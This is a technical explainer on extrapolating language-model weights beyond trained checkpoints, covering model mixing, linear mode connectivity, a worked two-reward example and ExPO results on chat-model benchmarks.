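# Extrapolating model weights beyond the trained trade-off range

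## What it means to go past the trained range

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Anyone who has two checkpoints with the same layout can average them, or can subtract one from the other and apply the difference more than once. The second operation is called weight extrapolation. It produces a model on the straight line through the two checkpoints but beyond one of them, with weights that no training run has produced. The arithmetic needs no further training, and if the line runs from a less helpful model to a more helpful one, a point further along may be more helpful still. The new model may also write gibberish, or become more helpful but worse in every other respect.

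### Training a model toward several goals

A chat model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model mostly just continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model supplies the name, then continues with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Later training gets the model to answer and then stop.

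Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable, token by token. For a prompt x and a response y, they minimize −Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎), where π is the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs.

Preference training then starts from the SFT checkpoint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response above the other. Reinforcement learning next pushes the policy toward responses that score well. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses, of

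r(x, y) − τ log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)].

The second term is the KL penalty. Its log ratio, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty exists because a reward model is, in Lambert's account, at best a proxy for what people want, so a policy trained to maximize its score without constraint will eventually produce bad responses that score well.

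Direct preference optimization (DPO) reformulates the same objective so that the policy learns directly from preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation, in which a coefficient β takes the place of τ. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a newer family of methods, replaces the learned score with a check that a program can run, such as whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right.

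Developers usually want a model to meet more than one goal, such as writing summaries that are both complete and factual, or being both helpful and harmless as an assistant. A reward term measures each goal, and the simplest way to train on two of them is to maximize (1−μ)R₁ + μR₂, where the trade-off weight μ sets how much R₂ counts relative to R₁. The developer has to choose μ before training, so getting a different balance later requires another run.

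### Two ways to make the balance adjustable

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed choosing the trade-off between rewards after training. They train one specialist model per reward, all from the same starting checkpoint, and then mix the specialists' weights in the proportion the user prefers. In one test, they used RLHF to train two news summarizers from LLaMA-7b, a 7-billion-parameter language model, one with a reward model for completeness and the other with a reward model for factuality. Varying the mixing coefficient from 0 to 1 produced models whose scores formed a curve above the straight line between the two specialists' scores. The curve also passed through the scores of a model they had trained directly on the average of the two rewards.

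Mixing weights performed about as well as training a new model for each value of μ. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each set of models and an ideal point, where lower is better. The area was 0.367 for mixing and 0.340 for retraining on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts. A result from image generation is also relevant to extrapolation, because a mixture with a tenth or a fifth of a second specialist scored higher than the first specialist on the first specialist's own reward. The endpoint of a training run therefore need not be the best point for the reward used in that run, even among the points on a single line.

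*Rewarded soups* uses non-negative coefficients that sum to one, which keeps the mixtures in the region between the specialists. The weights can also be combined without these constraints.

The other approach trains a single weight-conditioned policy, which takes the trade-off weights as an input and is trained on many settings of them. A user then changes only this input, and the network's own weights stay fixed. Extrapolation here means choosing trade-off weights outside the range used in training. The danger comes from the unfamiliar input rather than from a change to the network.

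### Why a straight line works at all

A neural network's output depends on its weights in a highly non-linear way, so averaging the weights of two working networks often produces one that does not work. Two checkpoints have linear mode connectivity when every point on the straight segment between them performs about as well as the ends. The loss barrier measures departures from this as the largest amount by which the error on the segment exceeds a linear interpolation between the errors at its two ends.

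Whether two models' weights can be mixed successfully seems to depend mainly on whether both models started from the same pretrained weights. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 Large, one on positive film reviews and one on negative. As they moved the weights from one model to the other, the sentiment of the text shifted smoothly and its quality held steady. They then tried two small models that had the same architecture but were pretrained separately. Every mixture of these failed at basic language tasks, and grammar scores were high only at or near the unmixed models.

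Part of the reason is that a network has many equivalent arrangements. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the network's weights but not its behaviour, so averaging two independently trained networks blends unrelated neurons. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that independently trained models can be joined, up to the billion-parameter scale, once a matching procedure puts their weights in a common arrangement. Checkpoints fine-tuned from the same start already share an arrangement, and they tend to lie close together because fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) concludes from this that a shared history makes a good straight path plausible but does not guarantee one for arbitrary pairs of fine-tuned checkpoints.

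All of this concerns the segment between the checkpoints. The case for going further rests on an extra assumption, which Rofin and colleagues state. If the weights stay near the starting point θ₀, then some quality of the output, such as its positivity, follows the linear approximation

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

and a step past the trained endpoint should change the quality at the same rate as a step before it. They add a conjecture about why the step may be worth taking: the weights with the lowest training loss are not necessarily the weights with the most of the quality that the developer wanted. But the leading error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance. On a line that begins at θ₀, a point three times as far out as the trained model carries about nine times the error.

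The connectivity condition that Rame and colleagues rely on also suggests a limit. It says that each reward at a mixture of the specialists' weights should be at least as high as the same mixture of their rewards, which makes the reward curve between the specialists bow upward. If the curve keeps that concave shape beyond the specialists, the reward there lies on or below the extended straight line. Continuing past a specialist by half the distance between the two can then add at most half the reward gained by moving from one to the other, and it may lower the reward.

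### One symbol, three lines

Write θ_A and θ_B for the weights of two checkpoints, and λ for a model's position on the line through them:

θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B = θ_A + λ(θ_B − θ_A).

The formula gives checkpoint A at λ = 0 and checkpoint B at λ = 1. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the checkpoints, and values below 0 or above 1 extrapolate beyond them. The formula is the same throughout the literature, but the effect of extrapolating depends on which checkpoints are chosen as A and B.

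One option is to extrapolate from a model before preference training through the same model after it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this method ExPO in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, with the SFT checkpoint at λ = 0 and the model after RLHF or DPO at λ = 1. The difference θ_B − θ_A is then the whole update, or task vector, of preference training. At λ = 1.5 the model receives one and a half times that update, including any habit that training instilled by accident, such as a tendency to give long answers.

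Another choice runs from one specialist through another. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, use two coding models trained against looser and stricter tests; Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, use pairs fine-tuned toward opposite styles, such as formal and informal. If both specialists come from a start θ₀, with updates u_A and u_B, the line becomes

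θ(λ) = θ₀ + (1−λ)u_A + λu_B.

At λ = 1.5, the model's update is 1.5 times B's minus 0.5 times A's. The two coefficients always add up to one, so whatever the specialists learned in common stays at its original strength, and only their difference grows. This makes the direction cleaner than in ExPO if the runs were well matched. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues ask that the runs share a starting point and differ in only one interpretable way, because otherwise nobody can tell which difference caused the behaviour beyond the trained range.

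Rofin and colleagues also moved the pretrained model, θ₀, along the difference between their two specialists, using θ₀ + α′(θ⁺ − θ⁻), where θ⁺ is the positive reviewer and θ⁻ the negative one. This path is easily confused with the line through the specialists. It is parallel to that line but generally does not meet it, because it leaves out what the two updates have in common. Models on the line through the specialists kept writing like film reviews, whereas the shifted pretrained model changed its sentiment without taking on the genre.

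The remaining choice is to draw the line from an early to a late checkpoint of a single training run, so that λ measures training time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, take checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁ and aim at a later step t′, so that λ = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀). With checkpoints from steps 100 and 300, λ = 2 is a forecast of step 500, which can be checked by training the model to that step. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction between mixing fixed endpoints and extending the path of one evolving model. If t₀ is the start of the run, the line is geometrically the same as ExPO's, but the claim here is to predict further training, while ExPO claims to produce a better model.

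The papers' own symbols convert to λ as follows.

| Work | Model at λ = 0 | Model at λ = 1 | Symbol in the paper | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Wang and colleagues (ExPO) | SFT checkpoint | After RLHF or DPO | α | λ = 1 + α |
| Wang and colleagues | Early checkpoint of a run | Later checkpoint of the same run | β | λ = β |
| Zheng, Chambon and colleagues | Trained on looser tests | Trained on stricter tests | α | λ = α |
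| Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis | One extreme of a style | The opposite extreme | α | λ = α |
| Rame and colleagues | Specialist in reward 1 | Specialist in reward 2 | λ | Same, kept between 0 and 1 |

In the code and style papers, an α of 0.5 means a model halfway between the endpoints, but in ExPO it means a model half a step beyond the second endpoint. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis use λᵢ differently, for the share that each of several styles receives in a larger mixture.

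### Telling a gain from a failure

A higher score at λ = 1.5 than at λ = 1 is weak evidence by itself. The score may be the one used to train the update, in which case extrapolation is more or less designed to raise it. Or it may be the one used to pick λ = 1.5 from a dozen candidates, in which case the winning score is likely to be too high because the measurements are noisy. A real gain is an improvement that longer outputs alone do not explain, on a measure used for neither purpose. Length matters because both human and automatic judges tend to favour long answers, and preference training often lengthens them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues select the coefficient with a reward model that was not used to train the models under test, then evaluate the result on separate benchmarks. One of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, reports how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, both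 as a raw win rate and with a correction for length.

Degenerate output is repetitive, incoherent, unparsable or endless text. A common measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis measure the extrapolated model's perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text, where a sharp rise shows that it no longer models language well. Rofin and colleagues instead use a second model to measure the perplexity of text that the extrapolated model wrote. This second method can give repetitive text a good score, because a loop is easy to predict. In their failed mixtures of separately pretrained models, wherever perplexity fell below its value for the unmixed models, the variety of the text had also collapsed. Counting distinct word sequences detects this repetition. For code, useful measures are the share of answers that a program cannot parse and the share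 that reach the length limit.

Over-optimization is harder to see because the text stays fluent. The measured reward rises while performance on the intended goal falls. Detecting this requires two scores at each λ, one from the proxy used in training and one from an independent measure of the goal, ideally human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this approach in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also considered the amount of preference data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the best attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K), so the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of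 comparisons.

Their experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not change the policy's weights, so the lesson applies to weight extrapolation only by analogy, but the analogy is still worrying. Near the starting model, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so on ExPO's line a model at λ = 2 has about four times the divergence of the aligned model. The KL penalty helped determine where training stopped, but the extrapolation step has no such penalty.

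When there are several rewards, the most important kind of over-optimization is one-term over-optimization, in which one reward term rises at the expense of the other terms or the model's general ability. The rise may be real. For example, an assistant can become more harmless by every independent measure because it now refuses ordinary requests. Detecting this requires a score for every reward term at each λ and tests of general ability that were not used in training. Some loss is expected when extrapolating along a line between two specialists. The weighted sum (1−μ)R₁ + μR₂ gives R₁ a negative weight when μ exceeds 1, so training with that setting would reward the model for doing worse on R₁. The nearest equivalent in weight space is a step past the second specialist, which subtracts part of the first specialist's update.

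## A two-reward example worked by hand

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution for any choice of trade-off weights, including weights above one or below zero. This solution is the policy a developer is requesting with an out-of-range setting. A toy model with two weights and two rewards shows how closely extrapolation reproduces that policy, and with what drawbacks.

### The ideal policy for any trade-off weights

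Write π_ref for the reference policy, usually the SFT model, and β for the strength of the KL penalty (τ in the objective given earlier). *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing model outputs, derives the best policy for a single prompt with a Lagrange multiplier c, which makes the probabilities of all possible responses y add up to one. At the maximum, every response satisfies

r(y) − β(log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + c = 0,

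and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. With several rewards, r becomes a weighted sum and the ideal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β).

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive this version for any real weights wᵢ, positive or negative.

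The weights enter only through the ratios wᵢ/β, so doubling all the weights is the same as halving β. Suppose there are only two possible responses, π_ref gives them equal probability, and one scores a point higher. With w = 1 and β = 1, the ideal policy produces the better response e ≈ 2.7 times as often as the other, or 73% of the time. Doubling w or halving β raises the share to 88%. With w = −1 and β = 1, the share is 27%. The weights (2, 2) therefore give the same trade-off as (1, 1) with a weaker penalty, whereas (1.5, −0.5) favors lower scores on the second reward.

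However small β becomes, the reference policy π_ref still limits the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those that π_ref supports.

If π₁ and π₂ are the ideal policies for each reward alone, the combined policy can also be written as

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−w₁−w₂) · π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂.

At (1.5, −0.5), the reference policy cancels, leaving π₁^1.5/π₂^0.5. With one reward and w₁ = λ, the expression is π_ref^(1−λ) · π₁^λ, so λ = 2 gives exactly the policy for half the penalty. *RLVF* (2024) arrives at a similar form, in which lowering β amplifies the difference between two policies.

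These formulas mix output probabilities. Weight extrapolation applies similar coefficients to the network's weights, which can produce a different policy. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under a KL penalty, in some cases no interpolation of the specialists' weights gives the ideal policy.

### Two specialists that stop halfway

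The following example is only an illustration, in the spirit of the quadratic analysis with which Rame and colleagues justify mixing specialists. The model has two weights, x and y (no longer a prompt and a response), and starts at (0, 0). The rewards are

R₁ = −(x−2)² − y²

R₂ = −x² − (y−2)².

R₁ has its maximum at (2, 0) and R₂ at (0, 2), and both maxima are 0. A penalty of x² + y², the squared distance from the start, stands in for the KL penalty. Training specialist 1 means maximizing R₁ − x² − y². The derivatives are 4 − 4x and −4y, so training stops at (1, 0), halfway to the peak of R₁. By symmetry, specialist 2 stops at (0, 1).

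The line through both specialists consists of the points (λ, 1−λ), with specialist 1 at λ = 1 and specialist 2 at λ = 0. The line from the start through specialist 1, the kind ExPO uses, consists of the points (λ, 0) and also reaches specialist 1 at λ = 1.

| λ | Through the specialists | R₁ | R₂ | From the start | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | −5 | −1 | (0, 0) | −4 | −4 |
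| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | −5 | (1, 0) | −1 | −5 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | −8.5 | (1.5, 0) | −0.25 | −6.25 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | −1 | −13 | (2, 0) | 0 | −8 |

On the line through the specialists, R₁ improves until λ = 1.5 and returns to its trained value by λ = 2, while R₂ falls throughout. On the line from the start, R₁ reaches its maximum at λ = 2. A developer who tuned λ for R₁ alone would choose 1.5 on the first line and 2 on the second, and the second choice is better on both rewards.

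Going past λ = 1 on any line through two specialists subtracts part of the other specialist's update. Here the subtracted part is (λ−1) times specialist 2's update, (0, 1), and it is the only difference between this line and the line from the start. Specialist 1 contains none of specialist 2's update, so the subtraction pushes y below zero, which lowers both rewards. At λ = 1, R₁ rises by 2 points per unit of λ on both lines, but R₂ falls by 6 points per unit on the line through the specialists and by only 2 on the line from the start. The subtraction therefore lowers only R₂ at first, and begins to lower R₁ as y moves further from zero.

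Extrapolation can also be compared with retraining. Maximizing w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ minus the penalty gives

x = 2w₁/(1+w₁+w₂), y = 2w₂/(1+w₁+w₂),

as long as 1+w₁+w₂ is positive. Trade-off weights of (λ, 1−λ) lead to the point (λ, 1−λ), so on the line through the specialists extrapolation gives exactly the model that retraining would give. The fall in R₁ after λ = 1.5 is therefore no error of extrapolation. At λ = 2 the equivalent training objective is 2R₁ − R₂ minus the penalty, and its best point sacrifices some R₁ to push R₂ lower.

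The coefficients do not match in this way along the line from the start. Doubling w₁ with w₂ = 0 moves the retrained model to x = 4/3, whereas doubling the update moves it to x = 2. Retraining reaches x = 1.5 only if the developer triples w₁, and it approaches x = 2 only as the penalty vanishes. A modest step in weight space can therefore undo much more of the penalty than its coefficient suggests.

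Shi and colleagues found a pattern like the first line's when they combined the output probabilities of real models. Starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, they trained one specialist on preferences for better answers and another on preferences for safer ones. They then moved the weights on the two from (1, 0) to (5, −4). The helpfulness score, from a reward model, rose from 7.28 to 8.68 at (4, −3) and then dropped to 7.49. Harmlessness fell at every step, from −8.26 to −14.88.

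### Why training has to stop short

Without the penalty, the specialists reach the peaks of their own rewards, at (2, 0) and (0, 2). R₁ is then −8(λ−1)² on the line through the specialists and −4(λ−1)² on the line from the start. Both expressions are zero at λ = 1 and negative beyond it, so any extrapolation lowers R₁.

Rame and colleagues prove a more general result for quadratic rewards that curve equally in every direction. If each specialist reaches the peak of its own reward, the best weights for any non-negative mix of the rewards lie between the specialists. They consider it reasonable to assume that fine-tuning reaches those peaks. The penalty in the example breaks that assumption, as would stopping training early.

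Specialists can also miss the peaks because they trained on mixed rewards. Suppose there is no penalty, one model trains on 0.75R₁ + 0.25R₂, and the other trains on the reverse. They finish at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). *Merge and Guide* (2025) gives the coefficient for combining such models as

λ = (s+μ−1)/(2s−1),

where s is the larger share in each training mix and μ is the share of R₁ that the user wants. With s = 0.75 and μ = 1, λ is 1.5, and the combined model lands exactly on (2, 0), the peak of R₁. In this case subtracting the other model's update helps, because the first model had moved y by 0.5 for the sake of R₂ and the subtraction removes that movement. The formula gives a λ above 1 whenever μ exceeds s.

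Zheng and colleagues state the same condition for chat models in their first-order argument for ExPO, which requires that the trained model not already be at a local maximum of alignment. They conjecture that preference training usually stops short of such a maximum because of the KL penalty and because the model receives the reward signal only through sampled text.

Liu and colleagues tested whether weaker penalties would help by adding λ times the aligned model's next-token scores to 1−λ times the SFT model's. This approximates the ideal policy for a penalty of β/λ, one token at a time. They first tried it on a summarizer built on T5-Large, a Google text model, and trained with β = 0.1. Coefficients above 1 improved its win rate, as judged by PaLM 2, a larger Google model. Models retrained with the correspondingly weaker penalties also improved, so the original penalty was probably too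 strong. For Zephyr-7b, an openly available chat model, λ = 1 already gave close to the best achievable score on the MT-Bench conversation benchmark. Whether a given coefficient helps can therefore vary between models, depending on how much room for improvement the original training left.

More training should shrink the useful extrapolation step. In the example, specialist 1 moves straight towards (2, 0), so a longer run leaves less distance to cover, but the best R₁ on the extended line is still zero. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that training for more epochs or at a higher learning rate raised the trained model's reward somewhat but lowered the best reward that extrapolation could reach. They suspect that the model had overfitted to superficial features such as answer length. If so, the extra training had made the direction of the update worse, which the example cannot represent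 because its path is fixed.

### When the reward is only a proxy

So far R₁ has been the goal itself. Now let the true goal be

G = −(x−1.2)² − y²,

with R₁ as a proxy that points in the right direction but puts the peak too far out. On the line from the start, G improves from −0.04 at λ = 1 to its maximum of 0 at λ = 1.2. It is back to −0.04 at λ = 1.4 and down to −0.64 at λ = 2. R₁ rises over the whole range. Choosing λ by R₁ would select the model at λ = 2, whose shortfall on the true goal is sixteen times that of the model the developer started with.

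The useful range for extrapolation is even smaller on the line through the specialists. G peaks at λ = 1.1 and falls below its value at specialist 1 once λ passes 1.2, because the subtraction moves y away from zero as x approaches its best value.

The quantity that specialist 1 maximized, R₁ − x² − y², falls from −2 at λ = 1 to −4 at λ = 2, the same as before training. Going past λ = 1 along this line always worsens the original training objective, so it can bring a real gain only if the penalty was stronger than the true goal required. In this example the penalty was useful but slightly too strong. A penalty two-thirds as large would have stopped training at x = 1.2.

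Liu and colleagues produced this kind of over-optimization deliberately. They trained a small summarizer with a reward that checked only whether a summary's length was between 40 and 50. As λ increased, the length reward rose, but the PaLM 2 judge rated the summaries lower. A model can satisfy such a reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at an acceptable length. The judge also gave lower ratings to models retrained with weaker penalties, which suggests that the reward caused the decline more than the shortcut that avoids retraining did.

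### What the quadratic leaves out

Real reward surfaces are not quadratic. Rame and colleagues defend the approximation for weights that stay within a small neighbourhood, and extrapolation moves towards or past its edge. Because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, three accurate measurements on a line would determine its value at every other point on that line, whereas a real reward can improve steadily for some distance and then collapse.

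The example also gives both rewards the same curvature in both directions. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the curvatures differ, with rewards −(x−1)² − (y−1)² and −(x−3)² − 4(y+1)², which peak at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The best point for an equal mix is (2, −0.6), but averaging the two peaks gives (2, 0). Every point on the line through the peaks satisfies x + y = 2, so no value of λ gives the best point. In a large network, the curvature differs across a huge number of directions, and the same λ applies to all of them.

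The two-weight example also doesn't represent broken text. At (5, −4), it only gives poor scores, with R₁ at −25 and R₂ at −61. When Shi and colleagues merged the weights of their two safety-experiment specialists at the same setting, the model answered a test question with one word repeated over and over. Combining the specialists' output probabilities at (5, −4) still produced readable, though harmful, text. That method has limits too. In a demonstration with Zephyr-7b by Liu and colleagues, words began to run together at λ = 10.

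## ExPO: amplifying an alignment update in chat models

ExPO takes the weight change that DPO or RLHF made to a chat model's SFT checkpoint and adds a further fraction of it, such as 0.3, to the trained model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first posted the method under another title in 2024, then published it as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Some results changed between versions. For example, the largest gain on the MT-Bench conversation benchmark is 0.66 points in one version and 0.37 in the ACL version. The figures below are from the ACL version.

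### The first-order argument

Preference training usually changes a model's weights very little. Zheng and colleagues measured the change in zephyr-7b-dpo, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Hugging Face released with its intermediate checkpoints. By their measure, the weights moved 0.988 between pretraining and the end of SFT, but only 0.036 between SFT and the end of DPO. One reason to expect this is the KL penalty. Another is that developers tend to run preference training at low learning rates for a few hundred steps.

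Small changes suit the linear approximation set out earlier. Let ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences, which a reward model can estimate. Write θ₀ for the SFT checkpoint, θ₁ for the preference-trained model and Δθ for the difference between them. The approximation makes the improvement over θ₀ proportional to λ, so at λ = 1 + α, with α above zero,

ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ ω(θ₁) + α[ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀)].

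The difference in brackets is positive if preference training helped, and an α of 0.5 should add half as much improvement as the training did.

The weak step is the assumption that alignment keeps rising along the update past the trained checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues support it with measurements between the two checkpoints, where the average reward for several openly available chat models rose steadily as λ went from 0 to 1 and the text remained fluent. This makes the linear approximation plausible in that range, but the derivation requires (1+α)Δθ to stay small and does not specify how small, so a developer has to find α by trial.

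To choose α, Zheng and colleagues set aside 1,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with preference labels from GPT-4. They generate answers at several values of α and keep the value with the highest average score from an outside reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The same α multiplies the update to every weight in the network. The search needs only enough hardware to run the model, not to train it, and each trial on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes on one data-centre GPU.

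### Cutting preference training short

If ExPO compensates for insufficient training, it should help most early in training. Zheng and colleagues tested this with the zephyr-7b-dpo recipe, which makes one pass of 478 steps through 61,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. They trained new models from the same SFT checkpoint for 10%, 20% and 40% of those steps, and used the released model as the 100% case. With only one pass, each percentage is also the share of the preference data that the model saw.

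They evaluated the models on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table gives both raw and length-controlled win rates.

| Preference data used | Best α | Raw win rate, DPO | Raw, with ExPO | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | – | 4.7% | – | 8.7% | – |
| 10% | 8.0 | 5.9% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6% | 22.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
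| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

ExPO raised the length-controlled rate of the model trained on 20% of the data from 12.9% to 21.3%. Full training reached 17.3% without ExPO, and even with ExPO it did slightly worse than the extrapolated 20% model. The short training run and the search together took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for the full run. The result for the 10% model is less convincing because, after extrapolation, it beat the fully trained model on the raw rate but was a point behind on the length-controlled rate.

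Zheng and colleagues also report average reward on the AlpacaEval instructions for the same experiment. Reward kept rising beyond the trained model, but more slowly than the linear approximation predicts. The SFT model scored 3.42 and the model trained on 20% of the data scored 4.70, a gain of 1.28. At α = 2.5, the formula predicts a further gain of 3.20, but the measured gain was 2.25. In the other runs, the measured gain was 59% of the prediction with 10% of the data, 83% with 40%, and 44% with all of it.

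Reward fell quickly once α passed its best value. For the 20% model, α = 4 gave a lower reward than no extrapolation. The 40% model was even more sensitive to α. The best value found was 0.5, and 0.6 was already worse than no extrapolation. When α was too large, the models wrote gibberish or failed to stop, so responses became abnormally long and reward collapsed. An α that works for one model is therefore a poor guide to the right α for another, even when both come from the same training recipe.

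### Why more training can make extrapolation worse

It's odd that the 20% model ends up ahead of models with two and five times as much training. All the runs began at the same θ₀. If longer training had only moved the weights further along the same line, as in the two-reward example, the best reachable reward would have stayed the same. It fell, so the longer runs must have changed the direction of Δθ.

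Zheng and colleagues attribute the change to length bias. In the UltraFeedback training data, preferred responses average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. A model can satisfy some of these preferences just by writing more, and they conjecture that it learns to do this more as training goes on. On the 1,000 held-out instructions, responses averaged 294 tokens after 20% of training and 407 after 40%. Adding half of the 40% update again raised the average to 594. Amplifying an update that already makes responses much longer lengthens them further, and such an update can be amplified less before the model stops producing sensible text.

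To test the explanation, they put the comparisons with the largest length differences first in the training data. They also varied the number of epochs (passes through the data), the learning rate and the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes). The table gives the results for models trained for 20% of the usual steps, or on the same data for more epochs. Reward is the average RM-Mistral-7B score on the held-out instructions.

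| Change to training | Reward, DPO | Length, DPO | Best α | Reward, with ExPO | Length, with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one epoch, learning rate 5e-7, AdamW) | 4.37 | 294 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| Largest length differences first | 5.05 | 748 | 0.4 | 5.11 | 875 |
| Two epochs | 4.93 | 338 | 0.3 | 5.06 | 362 |
| Three epochs | 4.47 | 323 | No gain | – | – |
| Learning rate 1e-6 | 5.20 | 374 | 0.5 | 5.54 | 495 |
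| Learning rate 2e-6 | 5.33 | 365 | 0.4 | 5.52 | 434 |
| AdaGrad optimizer | 3.42 | 246 | 15.0 | 6.25 | 603 |
| RMSprop optimizer | 4.88 | 344 | 0.4 | 5.08 | 381 |

Every change that improved the trained model lowered the best result ExPO could get from it. AdaGrad had the opposite effect, since it barely moved the model from its starting point, but multiplying that update by sixteen gave the highest reward in the table. A developer who plans to extrapolate would therefore choose different training settings from one who plans to release the trained checkpoint.

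The result of the length-sorted run is consistent with a spoiled direction, but it could also be explained by a reward model that favours long answers. In that case, some of ExPO's ordinary gain comes from lengthening, and a model that already writes 748 tokens has little left to gain that way. The default run fits this explanation, since its responses nearly doubled in length, to well beyond the average for preferred responses in the training data. But length can't explain everything, because models trained for two or three epochs wrote only slightly more than the default model and still gained almost nothing. For the three-epoch model, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the update had become too large for the linear approximation.

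### Twelve released chat models

The main test of ExPO's practical value used twelve openly available models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For these models, Zheng and colleagues searched only extrapolation strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The first five models in the table had been trained with DPO on a fixed set of preferences, the next two with several rounds of DPO, and the last five with online RLHF, in which the model generates new responses as it trains. MT-Bench consists of open-ended questions over several turns, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

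| Model | α | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 0.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 | 6.85 → 6.87 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 0.1 | 10.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 | 7.02 → 7.06 |
| tulu2-7b | 0.5 | 8.5 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 11.7 | 6.35 → 6.38 |
| tulu2-13b | 0.5 | 11.2 → 15.6 | 15.5 → 17.6 | 7.00 → 7.26 |
| tulu2-70b | 0.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 | 7.79 → 8.03 |
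| snorkel-7b-iter | 0.3 | 24.7 → 28.8 | 24.0 → 26.4 | 7.63 → 7.69 |
| llama3-8b-iter | 0.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 | 8.08 → 8.45 |
| starling-7b-alpha | 0.2 | 15.0 → 18.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 | 7.82 → 7.91 |
| starling-7b-beta | 0.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 | 25.8 → 26.4 | 8.10 → 8.18 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 0.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 | 5.17 → 5.26 |
| internlm2-7b | 0.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 | 7.72 → 7.80 |
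| internlm2-20b | 0.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 8.13 → 8.26 |

All three scores rose for all twelve models. The average gain was 4.4 points on the raw win rate and 2.1 on the length-controlled rate, so roughly half of the raw gain remains after correcting for length. That share varied widely between models. For example, internlm2-20b gained 10.1 points before the correction and 2.4 after it, whereas zephyr-7b-alpha kept nearly all of its gain. On MT-Bench, nine of the twelve models improved by 0.13 or less on a ten-point scale, and the scores have no error bars, so the individual differences there mean little.

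The search chose an α of 0.5, the largest value allowed, for seven of the models. Their best α may have been higher, so the table may understate how much ExPO could improve them. The narrow range was still a sensible precaution, because the 40% model had deteriorated abruptly just above 0.5.

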